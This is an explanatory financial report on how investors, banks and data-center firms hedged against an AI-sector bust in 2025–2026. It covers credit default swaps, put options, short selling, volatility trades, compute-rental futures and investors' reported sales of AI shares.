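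Recovery could be especially hard to guess for AI companies. Hull and White, in a paper on valuing credit default swaps, note that most methods assume recovery rates and the chance of default are independent. In an AI bust they probably wouldn't be. If several neoclouds failed at once, their lenders would all try to sell or rent out similar chips to customers who already had too many. Recoveries would be low just when defaults were common, and a CDS would pay out more than the assumed 40% recovery rate suggests.

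For companies in serious trouble, the price depends more and more on how much traders expect lenders to recover. Gavan Nolan, an executive director at S&P Global Market Intelligence, says this shift begins above about 1,000 basis points, as quoted in 凤凰网's *市场真慌了？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Financial Times report that Hedgeweek summarized. If everyone knew that CoreWeave would default next week, protection would cost about as much as the payout, so its price would reflect only the expected recovery. In October, CoreWeave's upfront price of $1.82 million was far below a payout of $6 million, so traders still saw a good chance that the company would survive.

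In an internal message that Colliander reports, CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, called the market's reaction irrational and said that the company's order backlog more than covers its debts. A backlog is a good reason for confidence if the customers can pay and the data centers open on time. But CoreWeave had run into data center delays in November 2025, according to IFR, and it was still making a loss while owing nearly $50 billion.

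### How a buyer profits without a default

Most people who buy protection on Oracle can profit without a default by selling their protection for more than it cost if the spread rises.

Suppose an investor bought $10 million of five-year protection on Oracle at the start of 2026, when the spread was 144 basis points, and sold it on October 19, when the spread was 322. The following figures assume a fixed premium of 100 basis points, a 40% recovery, a 4% interest rate and no trading costs. They also assume that the contract, which had about 4.2 years left by October, traded at the same spread as a new five-year contract.

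| Step | Money paid or received |
|---|---|
| Upfront payment in January | −$190,000 |
| Fixed premiums from January to October | −$80,000 |
| Upfront payment received from the new buyer in October | +$770,000 |
| Profit | +$500,000 |

The investor spent $270,000 and got back $770,000, even though Oracle paid all its debts on time. The new buyer paid that much because the old contract required premiums of only $100,000 a year, when the market price had risen to $322,000. In practice the profit would be somewhat smaller, because dealers take a margin and protection for 4.2 years often has a lower spread than protection for five.

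A hedge can therefore offset losses long before a default. The price of Oracle's bonds would have fallen as lenders became more worried. If the investor also owned some of those bonds, the $500,000 would have made up for some or all of the loss.

Altana Wealth, an investment firm, told the Financial Times that it made a trade like this in early October 2025, according to Wealth Professional. It bought Oracle protection that one of its managers thought was "egregiously mispriced." By December the spread was about 125 basis points, roughly three times its September level. Altana would have had a large gain on paper if it still held the contract.

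Buyers of protection lose money when investors become less worried about defaults. A primer from S&P Dow Jones Indices gives an example using a CDS index, a single contract that covers many companies. An investor buys $10 million of protection on an index of 100 riskier North American companies in November 2020, when the spread is 333 basis points, and exits in February 2021, when it has fallen to 283. By the primer's figures, the investor loses about $323,000 in three months, about $199,000 of it from the fall in the spread and the rest from premiums. (The primer misprints the final payment as $1,280,055.56, but its parts add up to $1,028,055.56.) An investor who buys protection too early can pay a lot in premiums before being proved right.

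### From almost no trading to $9 billion a week

In the six weeks to November 7, 2025, investors traded about $4.2 billion of Oracle protection, compared with less than $200 million in the same period of 2024, according to Bloomberg figures in LongPort's *CDS revival?*. Oracle was unusual in having a CDS market at all. IFR reports that its contracts had traded since at least 2007, while a liquid market for several other technology companies emerged only in autumn 2025:

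- CoreWeave's formed in late September.
- Meta's formed in late October, within hours of the company's announcement that it would sell $30 billion of bonds. That was the second of two deals that together roughly tripled its liabilities within a week.
- Nvidia's formed in mid-November, as news came out about the delays at CoreWeave, which is one of its partners.

A senior technology banker told IFR that this was a normal development for companies that had started to borrow heavily. That is reasonable, since lenders previously had little Meta debt to insure. The amounts were also small at first. By early December 2025, outstanding protection on Oracle had doubled in three months to $14.1 billion, but it was only $915 million on Alphabet, $627 million on Meta, $271 million on CoreWeave and $35 million on Nvidia.

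Trading grew much faster in the summer of 2026. Morgan Stanley tracks the CDS of seven companies: Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the chip company Broadcom. Investors traded less than $2 billion of these contracts a week in July and more than $9 billion a week in September, Hedgeweek reported. According to Goldman Sachs figures cited by 赵, trading in protection on individual AI companies had grown by 400% in a year, and the number of companies whose contracts were easy to trade had risen from four to between ten and twelve.

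Trading more than quadrupled from July to September, and new borrowing doesn't explain the jump very well. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies' borrowing had slowed since peaking in June. Lenders may have been belatedly hedging debt they had bought earlier, and July is often a quiet month, but the increase is too large for these factors to explain fully.

Part of the growth came from companies that traders had not previously seen as credit risks. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which runs AI data centers as well as launching rockets, had no CDS market until late June. Goldman trader Miles McCarthy, whom Zhao also cites, noted that chipmakers including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had begun to finance their customers or guarantee their debts. Investors started to treat the chipmakers as borrowers, and trading in their CDS rose about tenfold. Nvidia's guarantee for the OpenAI affiliate in August would have given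 investors good reason to do so.

Trading volume alone can't show that investors were becoming more fearful, because every contract has a seller as well as a buyer. Rehan Latif, Morgan Stanley's head of credit trading, told IFR in 2025 that some clients used CDS to hedge while others were "going long these names," meaning they sold protection because they expected the companies to be fine. But volume and prices both rose in autumn 2026, which probably means buyers were keener than sellers.

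Protection on AI companies is still a small part of the CDS market. The $16 billion outstanding on the five companies in December 2025 was less than 0.2% of the market for contracts on single borrowers. That market is worth about $9 trillion, according to ISDA figures in the BNN Bloomberg explainer, and most protection is on government debt.

AI companies account for more of the trading. Trading across the whole CDS market averages $16 billion a day, according to the explainer. Trading in swaps on the seven companies Morgan Stanley tracks averaged more than $1.8 billion a day in September, which would be about 11% of the market, though the two figures may cover different months.

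These totals also overstate how much money could change hands. If a fund buys $10 million of protection from a bank, and the bank buys $10 million from an insurer to cover itself, the total outstanding is $20 million. A default would cost the insurer at most $10 million, which the bank would pass on to the fund. S&P Dow Jones Indices cites 2019 ISDA estimates of $10 trillion outstanding on companies, governments and indices together, but only $1.5 trillion after contracts like these cancel out.

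赵 compares the boom to 2007, the last time ordinary investment funds bought so much protection on single companies. The comparison is fair for the speed of growth but not for the size of the market, which has shrunk since 2007, when more than $60 trillion of protection was outstanding. Much of that decline comes from clearing away contracts that offset each other, so risk has fallen by less than the total amount of protection.

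### What happened to prices

Oracle has the longest useful record of swap prices among the heavily indebted AI companies. The table shows its five-year swap spread on dates when news reports mentioned it, and the chance of default that spread implies if lenders recover 40% of what they are owed.

| Date | Spread in basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 | 6% |
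| December 2025 | about 125 | 10% |
| Start of 2026 | 144 | 11% |
| Late July 2026 | 212 | 16% |
| October 19, 2026 | 322 | 24% |

Oracle's spread reached a record long before October. BondbloX's *Oracle's 5Y CDS Spread Hits All Time Highs* reported it above 198 basis points, already higher than during the 2008 financial crisis. It rose to 212 in July because traders were trying to judge the effect of cheap, open-source AI models from China on the profits from renting out computing power, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026).

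But Oracle's spread rose most sharply from August to October 2026, by 110 basis points, compared with 68 in the first seven months of the year. Marcetic was therefore right that something changed in autumn 2026, though the worry had begun a year earlier.

For much of that year, lenders worried mostly about Oracle and a few weaker companies. Investors were still willing to lend to Oracle at the right price. Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025) reported that Oracle's CDS prices reached their highest level in almost 20 years in December 2025, but that investors had just tried to buy five times as much of its new debt as was on offer.

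S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) found a similar split in early March. It examined "Company A," an AI cloud business whose description fits Oracle. Protection on $10 million of that company's debt cost about $164,000 a year on February 27. The same protection for similarly rated technology companies averaged about $68,000 a year through mid-February, and spreads on the CDS indices for technology companies with middling credit ratings were near ten-year lows. If lenders had feared a general collapse of the AI boom, they should have been demanding more from the other companies too.

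Credit default swaps on Meta, Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon reached record prices in October, according to 凤凰网. The spread on SpaceX's swaps rose to 226 basis points, about double the 110 at which they first traded in late June. Oracle's credit rating had also fallen to one step above junk, the label for debt that rating agencies consider risky.

Prices also changed sharply from day to day, so a spread needs a date to be meaningful. CoreWeave's spread closed at 1,117 basis points on October 14, according to 赵. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report from October 15 that the spread had peaked above 1,140 and then fallen to about 1,038. By October 20 it was about 1,090. Under the earlier assumptions, the upfront payment for $10 million of protection would have been about $1.94 million at the peak and $1.69 million at 1,038, a difference of about $250,000.

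The rest of the corporate debt market was much calmer. In mid-October the main CDS index of 125 investment-grade North American companies rose by only 4.4 basis points in a week, to 62.5, while spreads on the leading AI companies could move by 30 in a day, according to Goldman figures that 赵 reports. So AI spreads probably didn't rise simply because lenders had become nervous about companies in general.

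Protection on Meta, at 108 basis points, cost over 70% more than protection on a typical investment-grade company. Meta was making about $60 billion a year in profit when IFR wrote about it in December 2025, so it would be surprising if lenders thought it that much more likely to default. Nolan's explanation, quoted by 凤凰网, is that the prices include a premium for complexity, because the companies' finances are so entangled that outsiders struggle to judge the risk.

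The price may also reflect hedging by shareholders. Jim Caron, an investment chief at Morgan Stanley Investment Management, told the Financial Times that some of the demand came from share investors who wanted a cheap hedge for their technology holdings. A fund that owns Meta shares might buy protection on Meta's debt because it expects the spread to rise when the shares fall, even if it thinks a default is almost impossible. These purchases push up the price, so they may account for part of the rise in Meta's implied chance of default from 5% to 9%.

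## What other protection can investors buy?

Shareholders can protect themselves by buying put options, selling shares short or trading the volatility of share prices. Companies that own AI chips have also begun looking for contracts that pay out when computing power gets cheaper. On October 31, 2026, a day after the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 2.9%, the Wall Street Journal reported high demand for such hedges, according to EconoTimes' *Investors Seek AI Hedges as Tech Stocks Fall* (2026).

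Some of the demand came from people who had become rich on technology shares and now cared more about keeping the money than making more. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* quotes Stephen Solaka, a senior vice president at Gateway Investment Advisers, who told the Journal that "they're quitting to hedge their stock," because some companies restrict their employees' trades. Dave Olsen, the president of Jump Trading, which is developing new AI hedges, told the Journal that "you don't need to be bearish to want some insurance." Someone whose savings are mostly in one company's shares, for example, has good reason to hedge even if they think the company will do well.

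### Put options on CoreWeave

Some of the puts in the Journal's report gave the right to sell CoreWeave shares at a fixed price of $35, called the strike price, until a date in 2028. The shares were trading at $55.16 on October 30.

Suppose an investor owns 1,000 shares, worth $55,160, and they fall to $15 each. Without puts, the investor loses $40,160. With puts on all the shares, the investor can sell them for $35,000 and loses $20,160, plus whatever the puts cost. The puts don't cover the first $20.16 of each share's fall, so they work like home insurance with a large deductible.

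The price of an option is called its premium. The next table assumes a premium of $8 a share. This figure is invented, but it is close to what the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options, gives for a very volatile share.

| CoreWeave share price at expiry | Result without puts | Result with puts |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | $19,840 gain | $11,840 gain |
| $55.16 | zero | $8,000 loss |
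| $35 | $20,160 loss | $28,160 loss |
| $27 | $28,160 loss | $28,160 loss |
| $15 | $40,160 loss | $28,160 loss |
| $0 | $55,160 loss | $28,160 loss |

At this premium, the puts leave the investor better off only if the shares fall by more than 51%. Selling half the shares would often work better. It costs nothing and leaves the investor with more money than buying the puts at any final share price below $71.16. If the shares fall to $15, an investor who sold half loses only $20,080. The puts make more sense for someone who can't sell, would owe a lot of tax on a sale, or wants to keep most of the profit if CoreWeave recovers strongly.

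Puts that expire sooner are much cheaper. On October 14, someone bought 26,000 CoreWeave put contracts, each covering 100 shares, with a strike price of $37.50 and an expiry date of December 18. They cost $0.74 a share, or about $1.9 million in total, according to 中金在线's *私人信贷泡沫担忧升温! CoreWeave(CRWV.US)重挫15%后交易员买入“泡沫看跌期权”押注进一步下跌* (2026). CoreWeave's share price had to fall another 42% in about two months for the buyer to break even. If it fell to $15, the puts would pay out $58.5 million.

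Scott Bauer, the head of Prosper Trading Academy in Chicago, called these "bubble puts". He suspected the buyer was hedging other shares that tend to move with CoreWeave, or even the whole Nasdaq. He also guessed that the buyer might be an early investor protecting the original purchase price, since CoreWeave went public at $40 a share. Both explanations are plausible, but a trader who owned no AI shares and expected a crash could have bought the same puts.

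Many other investors were buying CoreWeave puts too. The Jerusalem Post, citing the exchange operator Cboe, reports that trading in them reached a record in October and stayed high. On October 14, traders bought almost 200,000 put contracts, enough to cover 20 million shares. Trading in call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price, came to 106,000 contracts.

### Why options get expensive when shares swing widely

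Suppose a $55 share has an equal chance of ending the year at $45 or $65. A put with a strike price of $35 is worthless, because the share never falls that far. Now suppose the share has an equal chance of ending at $15 or $95. Its average price is still $55, but the put pays $20 half the time, so it is worth about $10. Wider swings make a put more valuable because its owner gains from a deep fall but doesn't lose more when the share rises.

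Volatility measures the size of these swings. At a volatility of 30%, a share ends the year within about 30% of where it started roughly two-thirds of the time. The table shows the price the Black-Scholes formula gives for the $35 CoreWeave put, assuming it expires in January 2028 and interest rates are 4%.

| Volatility | Premium per share |
|---|---|
| 30% | $0.40 |
| 60% | $3.50 |
| 90% | $7.80 |
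| 120% | $12.20 |

When volatility triples from 30% to 90%, the premium rises about twentyfold. Puts are therefore most expensive just after a sharp fall, when many investors first want protection. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on the day of the $1.9 million trade.

### Credit default swaps as a substitute

High option prices gave shareholders a reason to hedge with CDS instead. How well this works depends on how far the spread rises when the shares fall. In the invented example from the first section, an investor paid $700,000 for one-year puts that gave the right to sell $10 million of shares for $9 million. If the shares fall 30%, to $7 million, the puts pay $2 million. If the shares are Meta's and the investor instead buys $45 million of CDS protection at October's spread of 108 basis points, it costs about $486,000 a year, less than the puts. If the spread then doubles, the protection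 gains about $2 million in value, but if the spread rises only to 135 basis points, it gains only about $520,000.

A company's shares can fall a long way while its CDS spread barely moves. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year, and investors value its shares at 25 times its profit, or $1.5 trillion. If they decide AI won't make its profits grow much, they might pay only 15 times. Its shares would fall by 40%. But the company would still earn $60 billion a year and could repay its lenders as easily as before, so a shareholder who had hedged with CDS would get almost nothing.

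CDS are a more reliable hedge for shareholders when the borrower is weak, because bad news about its business threatens lenders and shareholders alike. *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (Wise, 2026) reports that CoreWeave first sold its bonds at yields of 9.6% to 9.8%, and that the yield reached 15% by October 13. Its shares then fell 48% by late November. CDS on CoreWeave would probably have helped its shareholders, but by mid-October they already cost about 11% a year. CDS on Meta were cheap but might not help a shareholder.

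Spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle all rose in October, according to data from the bond data company Solve, reported by EconoTimes. Solve's co-founder Eugene Grinberg took this as a sign of "broad market concern about the sector" rather than trouble at particular companies. That's reasonable, but spreads would also have risen together if shareholders were buying CDS on all five as a cheap substitute for puts.

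### Short selling

Someone who borrows and sells 1,000 CoreWeave shares at $55.16 makes $40,160 if they buy them back at $15. The short seller pays a fee to borrow the shares but no premium, and profits from the first dollar of the fall.

The most this short seller can make is $55,160, if CoreWeave's shares become worthless. But the possible loss has no limit. If the shares rise to $150, the short seller loses $94,840, and if they rise to $300, the loss is $244,840. As the price rises, the broker also demands more cash as security. A short seller who can't provide it has to buy the shares back at the higher price, even if the company fails a month later.

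Short sellers of CoreWeave made about $806 million on paper when its shares fell 15.5% on October 14, according to Ortex data in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave shorts collected $806 million in paper profit in a single day* (2026). This implies that they had shorted about $5.2 billion of shares, so a rise of the same size would have cost them about as much. If many of them then rushed to buy shares back, they would push the price up further, which traders call a short squeeze.

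Short selling can also be a hedge. An investor with $10 million of Nvidia shares might short $2 million of CoreWeave shares, expecting them to fall much more in an AI crash. If Nvidia falls 10% and CoreWeave falls 50%, the $1 million gain on CoreWeave offsets the loss on Nvidia. But if CoreWeave doubles because another company offers to buy it, while Nvidia falls 10%, the investor loses $3 million.

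### Trading volatility

Hedge funds can also use options to bet that share prices will swing more widely, without betting on the direction. For example, a fund can buy both a put and a call on the same share. If its price moves far enough either way, one of the options pays more than both cost.

A fund can sell its options before they expire. In the table above, the CoreWeave put costs $7.80 at a volatility of 90% and $12.20 at 120%. If the volatility traders expect rises from 90% to 120% soon after a fund buys the put, the fund can sell it for about $4.40 more per share, even if the share price hasn't moved. An option's implied volatility is the volatility that its price corresponds to, and many funds watch it more closely than the share price.

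By early December 2026, hedge funds were buying more long-dated options because they expected a turbulent 2027. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds build long-dated volatility bets amid AI market uncertainty*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, lists worries about AI share prices, geopolitical tensions and possible disruption to technology shares. Antoine Porcheret of Citigroup said investors were increasingly buying protection against volatility further ahead, rather than betting that spikes would quickly reverse.

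Nvidia was a popular target because its long-dated options were unusually cheap. Banks sell structured products, such as notes whose payouts depend on Nvidia's share price, and then trade options to offset their own risk. That trading had pushed down the implied volatility of Nvidia's long-dated options, which lowered their price.

Some funds bought forward volatility, a position on how widely prices will swing during a later period. Suppose six-month options on a share have an implied volatility of 50%, and one-year options have 45%. A fund can buy the one-year options and sell the six-month ones, which leaves it with a position mainly on the second half of the year. The square of volatility adds up over time, so the implied volatility for those six months is:

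√((0.45² × 1 − 0.50² × 0.5) / 0.5) = 39%

The fund will probably profit if traders expect swings of more than 39% when the first six months are over. The trade gets cheaper as short-dated options become more expensive compared with long-dated ones. Hervé Guyon of Société Générale said this was happening, particularly for technology shares and the Nasdaq. But the fund has also sold options, so it can lose money if a crash comes in the first six months.

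Other popular volatility trades could do badly in an AI crash:

- Some funds sold options on the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, and bought cheaper ones on the Euro Stoxx 50, a European index. An AI crash would probably shake US shares more, because most of the big AI companies are American. The funds would then lose more on the options they had sold than they gained on the European ones.
- Dispersion trades usually involve buying options on individual companies and selling options on an index. They profit when shares swing widely in different directions, because the swings partly cancel out in the index. They did well in November, but they may lose money if all the shares fall together.

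The growth in volatility trading is therefore weak evidence of how many funds were protecting themselves from an AI crash. Funds that did buy protection might also struggle to sell it at a good price. On days in November when the S&P 500 fell by more than 3%, the gap between buying and selling prices often widened, particularly for individual companies. Porcheret warned that this could happen again.

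### Contracts on the price of computing power

A data center owner mainly needs protection against falling chip rents. A contract that pays out when rents fall would cover that risk better than puts on another company's shares.

Suppose a neocloud rents out 1,000 chips at $4 an hour each. (These numbers are invented.) It could fix its income by agreeing on a price of $3.80 with a trading firm. The firm would pay the neocloud the difference when the market rent is below $3.80, and the neocloud would pay the firm the difference when it is above. Or the neocloud could pay $0.20 per chip per hour for an option that guarantees a minimum of $3.50. The table shows what the neocloud earns per chip per hour.

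| Market rent | No contract | Fixed price of $3.80 | Minimum price of $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $3.80 | $4.80 |
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.80 | $3.80 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $3.80 | $3.30 |

If the rent falls to $2.50 for a year, the neocloud's income falls by about $13 million without a guaranteed minimum price, or about $6 million with one. A lender might charge a neocloud with this guarantee a lower interest rate.

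AI developers face the opposite risk from neoclouds, because they pay more when the price of computing rises. A developer and a neocloud could therefore reduce each other's risk by agreeing on a fixed price through a trading firm.

In October 2026 Jump Trading was putting together private contracts that would protect buyers against falling prices for computing power, and checking whether potential partners could pay what they might owe. It had just hired the founders of Itô Markets, a platform for trading computing power, to lead this work, according to McMurray in *The impending boom of compute trading markets*. Susquehanna, another trading firm, had heard from data centers and privately owned neoclouds that wanted to offset their exposure to chips, EconoTimes reports.

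CoreWeave itself has looked for a hedge against falling prices for memory chips, which it needs for its data centers. It had secured supply by agreeing to minimum prices, so it could overpay if the market price fell. The Next Web's *CoreWeave looks to Wall Street to hedge memory chips* reports that in July the company was exploring put options on memory prices, but had not yet made any trades and there was almost nothing to trade.

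By November, at least one company had hedged its chip rents. *Hyperbolic executes first customised OTC option* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Hyperbolic, a marketplace for computing power, bought an option from Luxor Technology to protect $5 million of revenue from renting out Nvidia's B200 chips. That amount is tiny compared with the rental income a large data center needs.

### Why the futures exchanges had to wait

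Private contracts are slow to negotiate, and each side has to trust the other to pay. Exchanges want to offer futures instead. These are standard contracts that fix a price for a later date, and anyone with an account could trade them. CME Group, a large US exchange operator, planned to launch two on October 5, 2026, according to its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). One would track the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip and the other the rent for its B200. Each contract would represent a month's rent for one chip, so a neocloud with 1,000 chips would need about 12,000 contracts to cover a year.

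The launch depended on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the US. In August the CFTC stopped exchanges from listing such contracts until it had heard from the public. CME and three rivals, including Intercontinental Exchange, were still waiting on October 21, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC received more than 100 responses. The agency also extended its review of CME's two contracts to November 9.

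The regulator has good reason to be cautious, because most of these futures would settle in cash and so need a trustworthy market price. But companies mostly negotiate rents in private, and the price of the same computing power can vary widely by provider, region and terms. The CFTC also worries, in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), that the largest companies could manipulate prices. For instance, if an index relied on few deals, a trader with a large futures position might profit by renting some chips at an unusual price.

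The companies that publish prices may also have ties to companies that trade on them. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, which produces the indexes for CME's futures, according to CME Group (2026). McMurray describes DRW as the most prominent firm moving into this market.

Even if regulators approve them, the futures will be an imperfect hedge for many data centers. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that its indexes track the hourly price of renting chips on demand from neoclouds. A company that rents out its chips for three years at a time may get a very different price. The futures also don't cover chips that nobody rents. If a glut forced a neocloud to cut its rent by 30% and still left a third of its chips idle, the futures would make up only for the lower rent.

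### How the tools compare

The table assumes that whoever sold the protection can pay.

| Tool | When it pays | Cost | Largest loss | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put option | The share falls below the strike price | A premium, which rises with volatility | The premium | The fall down to the strike price |
| Credit default swap | The borrower defaults, or the buyer sells after the spread rises | Regular premiums, often with an upfront payment | The total paid | A fall in the shares that doesn't worry lenders |
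| Short sale | The share falls | A fee for borrowing the shares | Unlimited | Losses on other shares, if the shorted share doesn't fall too |
| Buying volatility | Prices swing more widely than option prices implied | Premiums | The premiums, or much more if the fund also sells options | A slow, steady fall |
| Minimum rental price | The market rent falls below the minimum | A premium | The premium | Idle chips, and rents that differ from the index |

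## Which large investors, banks and insurers cut their exposure?

Most large investors whose moves are public sold some of their AI shares and kept the rest. Hedge funds also sold shares short, and several banks looked for outside investors to take part of the risk on loans they planned to keep. Other large investors bought more AI shares. Sales are much easier to see in public filings than hedges, so hedging may have been more common than it looks.

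Many of the sales came before October 2026, while AI shares were still rising. They support Jacobin's claim that people with money at stake had become more careful, but the sellers often had other motives too.

### Who bought and sold Nvidia over the summer?

Managers with more than $100 million of US shares have to report their holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The reports for September 30 came out by mid-November. A 13F doesn't list short positions or credit default swaps, and a manager's holdings may have changed since the quarter ended.

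The table shows how some investors' Nvidia holdings changed between the end of June and the end of September. The share numbers come from Yicai Global's *China’s Duan Slashes Nvidia Stake by Over 60%*, The Straits Times' *Soros joins family offices selling Nvidia last quarter* (2026) and 第一财经's *伯克希尔、桥水、潘兴广场、老虎环球三季度科技股投资思路各不同* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the filings. The values use the September 30 price implied by the filings, about $228 a share.

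| Investor | Change in Nvidia shares | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Technologies | −7.1 million (−99.7%) | −$1.6 billion |
| H&H, Duan Yongping's investment firm | −4.0 million (−63%) | −$910 million |
| Bridgewater | −1.2 million (−30%) | −$270 million |
| Soros Fund Management | −206,000 (almost −20%) | −$47 million |
| Perseverance Asset Management | −80,000 (−100%) | −$18 million |
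| Greenwoods Asset Management | +118,400 (new holding) | +$27 million |
| Tiger Global | +0.8 million (+7%) | +$180 million |
| ARK Investment Management | +1.2 million (+85%) | +$270 million |
| 64 Chinese funds that invest abroad | +3.3 million (+21%) | +$750 million |

Renaissance made the biggest sale in the table, which spared it about $500 million of losses, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies cuts Nvidia stake*. But Renaissance trades on signals from computer models, so it may have sold Nvidia for reasons unrelated to an AI bubble.

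Duan, a Chinese-American billionaire, is an even weaker example of an investor leaving AI. On November 13 he said he was still optimistic about Nvidia and had no plans to sell more for now, Yicai Global reports. He had also sold a large number of put options that day. The context suggests they were puts on Nvidia. If so, he had agreed to buy its shares at a fixed price should they fall, protecting more nervous investors.

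The Chinese funds bought Nvidia mostly because of index tracking. Index-tracking funds, which hold whatever shares are in an index, owned about 72% of the group's Nvidia shares. When savers put money into such a fund, it has to buy Nvidia regardless of anyone's opinion of the company.

Across all the filings, more than 3,180 institutions added Nvidia shares in the quarter and nearly 2,570 cut their holdings, though the cuts tended to be larger. That is consistent with some big holders taking profits while many smaller ones bought, but not with a general flight from AI. The share price rose 14% over the quarter, so sellers had no trouble finding buyers.

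Investors may sell a stock because its price has risen. If a fund wants at most 5% of its money in any one company and Nvidia grows to 8%, it has to sell some even if it expects further gains. The Straits Times describes the summer's sellers, who included at least a dozen family offices, as locking in gains. Family offices manage the money of very rich families. All of those that sold kept some Nvidia shares, worth more than $1 billion in total. Other family offices bought, including those of the Moreira Salles banking family in Brazil and the Van Tuyl family in Missouri.

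Anyone who sold in August to avoid an AI crash also happened to avoid a scandal at Nvidia. Its shares fell nearly 40% between October 6 and November 16, and part of that drop came after reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, may have been the target of a Chinese spy plot. Huang left the company on November 12.

### Selling one AI company to buy another

The hedge fund firm Bridgewater cut its exposure to some AI-related companies and increased it to others. It sold 69% of its Microsoft shares, 65% of its holding in Alphabet's main share class, 52% of its Amazon shares and about 18% of its Oracle shares, according to 第一财经. But it also doubled its stake in the memory chip maker Micron, nearly doubled its stake in Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, bought more than four times as many Qualcomm shares as it already had, and added to its Meta stake.

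These companies depend heavily on hyperscaler spending. If Amazon and Microsoft stopped building data centers, Micron would lose orders, so Bridgewater's trades would be a strange way to prepare for the end of the boom. They make more sense if Bridgewater thought the largest technology companies had become expensive compared with their suppliers. The trade probably did badly at first, since Micron was one of four memory companies that together lost more than $700 billion in market value within two weeks in October.

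Other well-known investors differed just as much:

- Pershing Square, Bill Ackman's firm, sold about a third of its Microsoft shares, worth about $1.1 billion, and 11% of its Meta shares. It still had more than $6 billion in Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- Tiger Global sold a fifth of its Meta shares, but it bought more Nvidia and increased its stake in Cerebras, a newer maker of AI chips, by 48%.
- Soros Fund Management sold some Nvidia and Amazon shares and bought 2.7 million Intel shares.
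- Berkshire Hathaway left its large stakes in Apple and Alphabet alone.
- Duquesne Family Office and Appaloosa Management sold all their shares in the chipmaker AMD, as Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut AMD exposure despite third-quarter gains* reports.
- Capricorn Investment Group, which belongs to Jeffrey Skoll, sold SpaceX shares worth almost $1.5 billion. SpaceX was its largest holding, and much of that company's business is rockets.

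According to Institutional Investor's *Hedgies Embrace Meta and Microsoft in Third Quarter*, several prominent hedge funds bought so much Meta and Microsoft stock that the companies immediately became top-ten holdings, or multiplied the stakes they already had. Pershing Square was therefore selling Microsoft while comparable firms were buying it.

The largest cut belonged to a fund that believed strongly in AI. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in the AI boom, reported holdings of $20.2 billion at the end of June and $1.6 billion at the end of September. It had come close to collapse in July and had to sell all its publicly traded shares, with the hedge fund firm Citadel as the buyer. (The reported fall may be exaggerated, because a 13F counts an option at the value of the shares it covers.)

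Situational Awareness then went back to betting on AI. Its biggest holding at the end of September was $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. SharonAI fell 58% in October, so the fund lost about $256 million if it kept all its shares. Its very large reduction in July shows that a fund can run out of money, not that it had changed its mind about AI.

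### What did hedge funds do when prices fell?

Better evidence for October comes from prime brokers, the parts of large banks that lend money and shares to hedge funds. They see their clients' trades every day, including short sales. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley publish totals for these trades without naming the clients.

Gross and net leverage, two measures used in these reports, help to separate hedging from selling. Suppose a fund has $100 million from its clients. It borrows to buy $130 million of shares and sells another $70 million short. Its gross leverage is the sum of the two positions, or 200% of its clients' money. Its net leverage is the difference between them, or 60%. The fund can reduce its risk in two ways.

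| | Gross leverage | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200% | 60% |
| After shorting another $15 million | 215% | 45% |
| After selling $15 million of the shares it owns | 185% | 45% |

Either choice reduces what the fund loses if all shares fall together, but only the first is a hedge.

In the first three weeks of October, Goldman's clients mostly hedged. Short sales of shares worldwide exceeded purchases by about five to one, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund short bets near five-year highs*. For funds that pick shares to own and to short, net leverage fell to nearly its lowest in three years while gross leverage rose. These funds did badly that month, especially those specializing in technology, media and telecoms, which had lost 7.4% by October 19.

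Hedge funds were also selective about what they shorted. On the day Jacobin published its article, they were, as a group, betting against much of the AI industry. Their ratio of owned to shorted shares in Goldman's basket of AI shares was lower than on 94% of days over the past year. But their net exposure to the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) was at a record high. A fund might take these positions if it expected weak AI companies to fail and strong ones to survive, or if it wanted a hedge that let it keep its favorite shares.

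Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds accelerate tech selling as Goldman questions AI trade* reports that hedge funds sold technology shares in late October at their fastest pace in two years. They sold about $20 billion over two weeks, according to Goldman's data, close to the $23 billion sold in a similar episode in July. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates* reports that in five trading days funds reversed all the net purchases of AI shares they had made since the start of 2025. Sales of shares they owned were 3.5 times new short sales. If that ratio applied to the whole $20 billion, about $15.6 billion came from selling shares they owned and $4.4 billion from shorting.

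Morgan Stanley's clients cut their overall exposure by about 7.8%, the most since its records began in 2016. Gross leverage at Goldman's US long-short clients fell by 8.7 percentage points to 207.5% in the week ending November 6, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026). A fall in gross leverage means funds were shrinking their positions rather than adding hedges.

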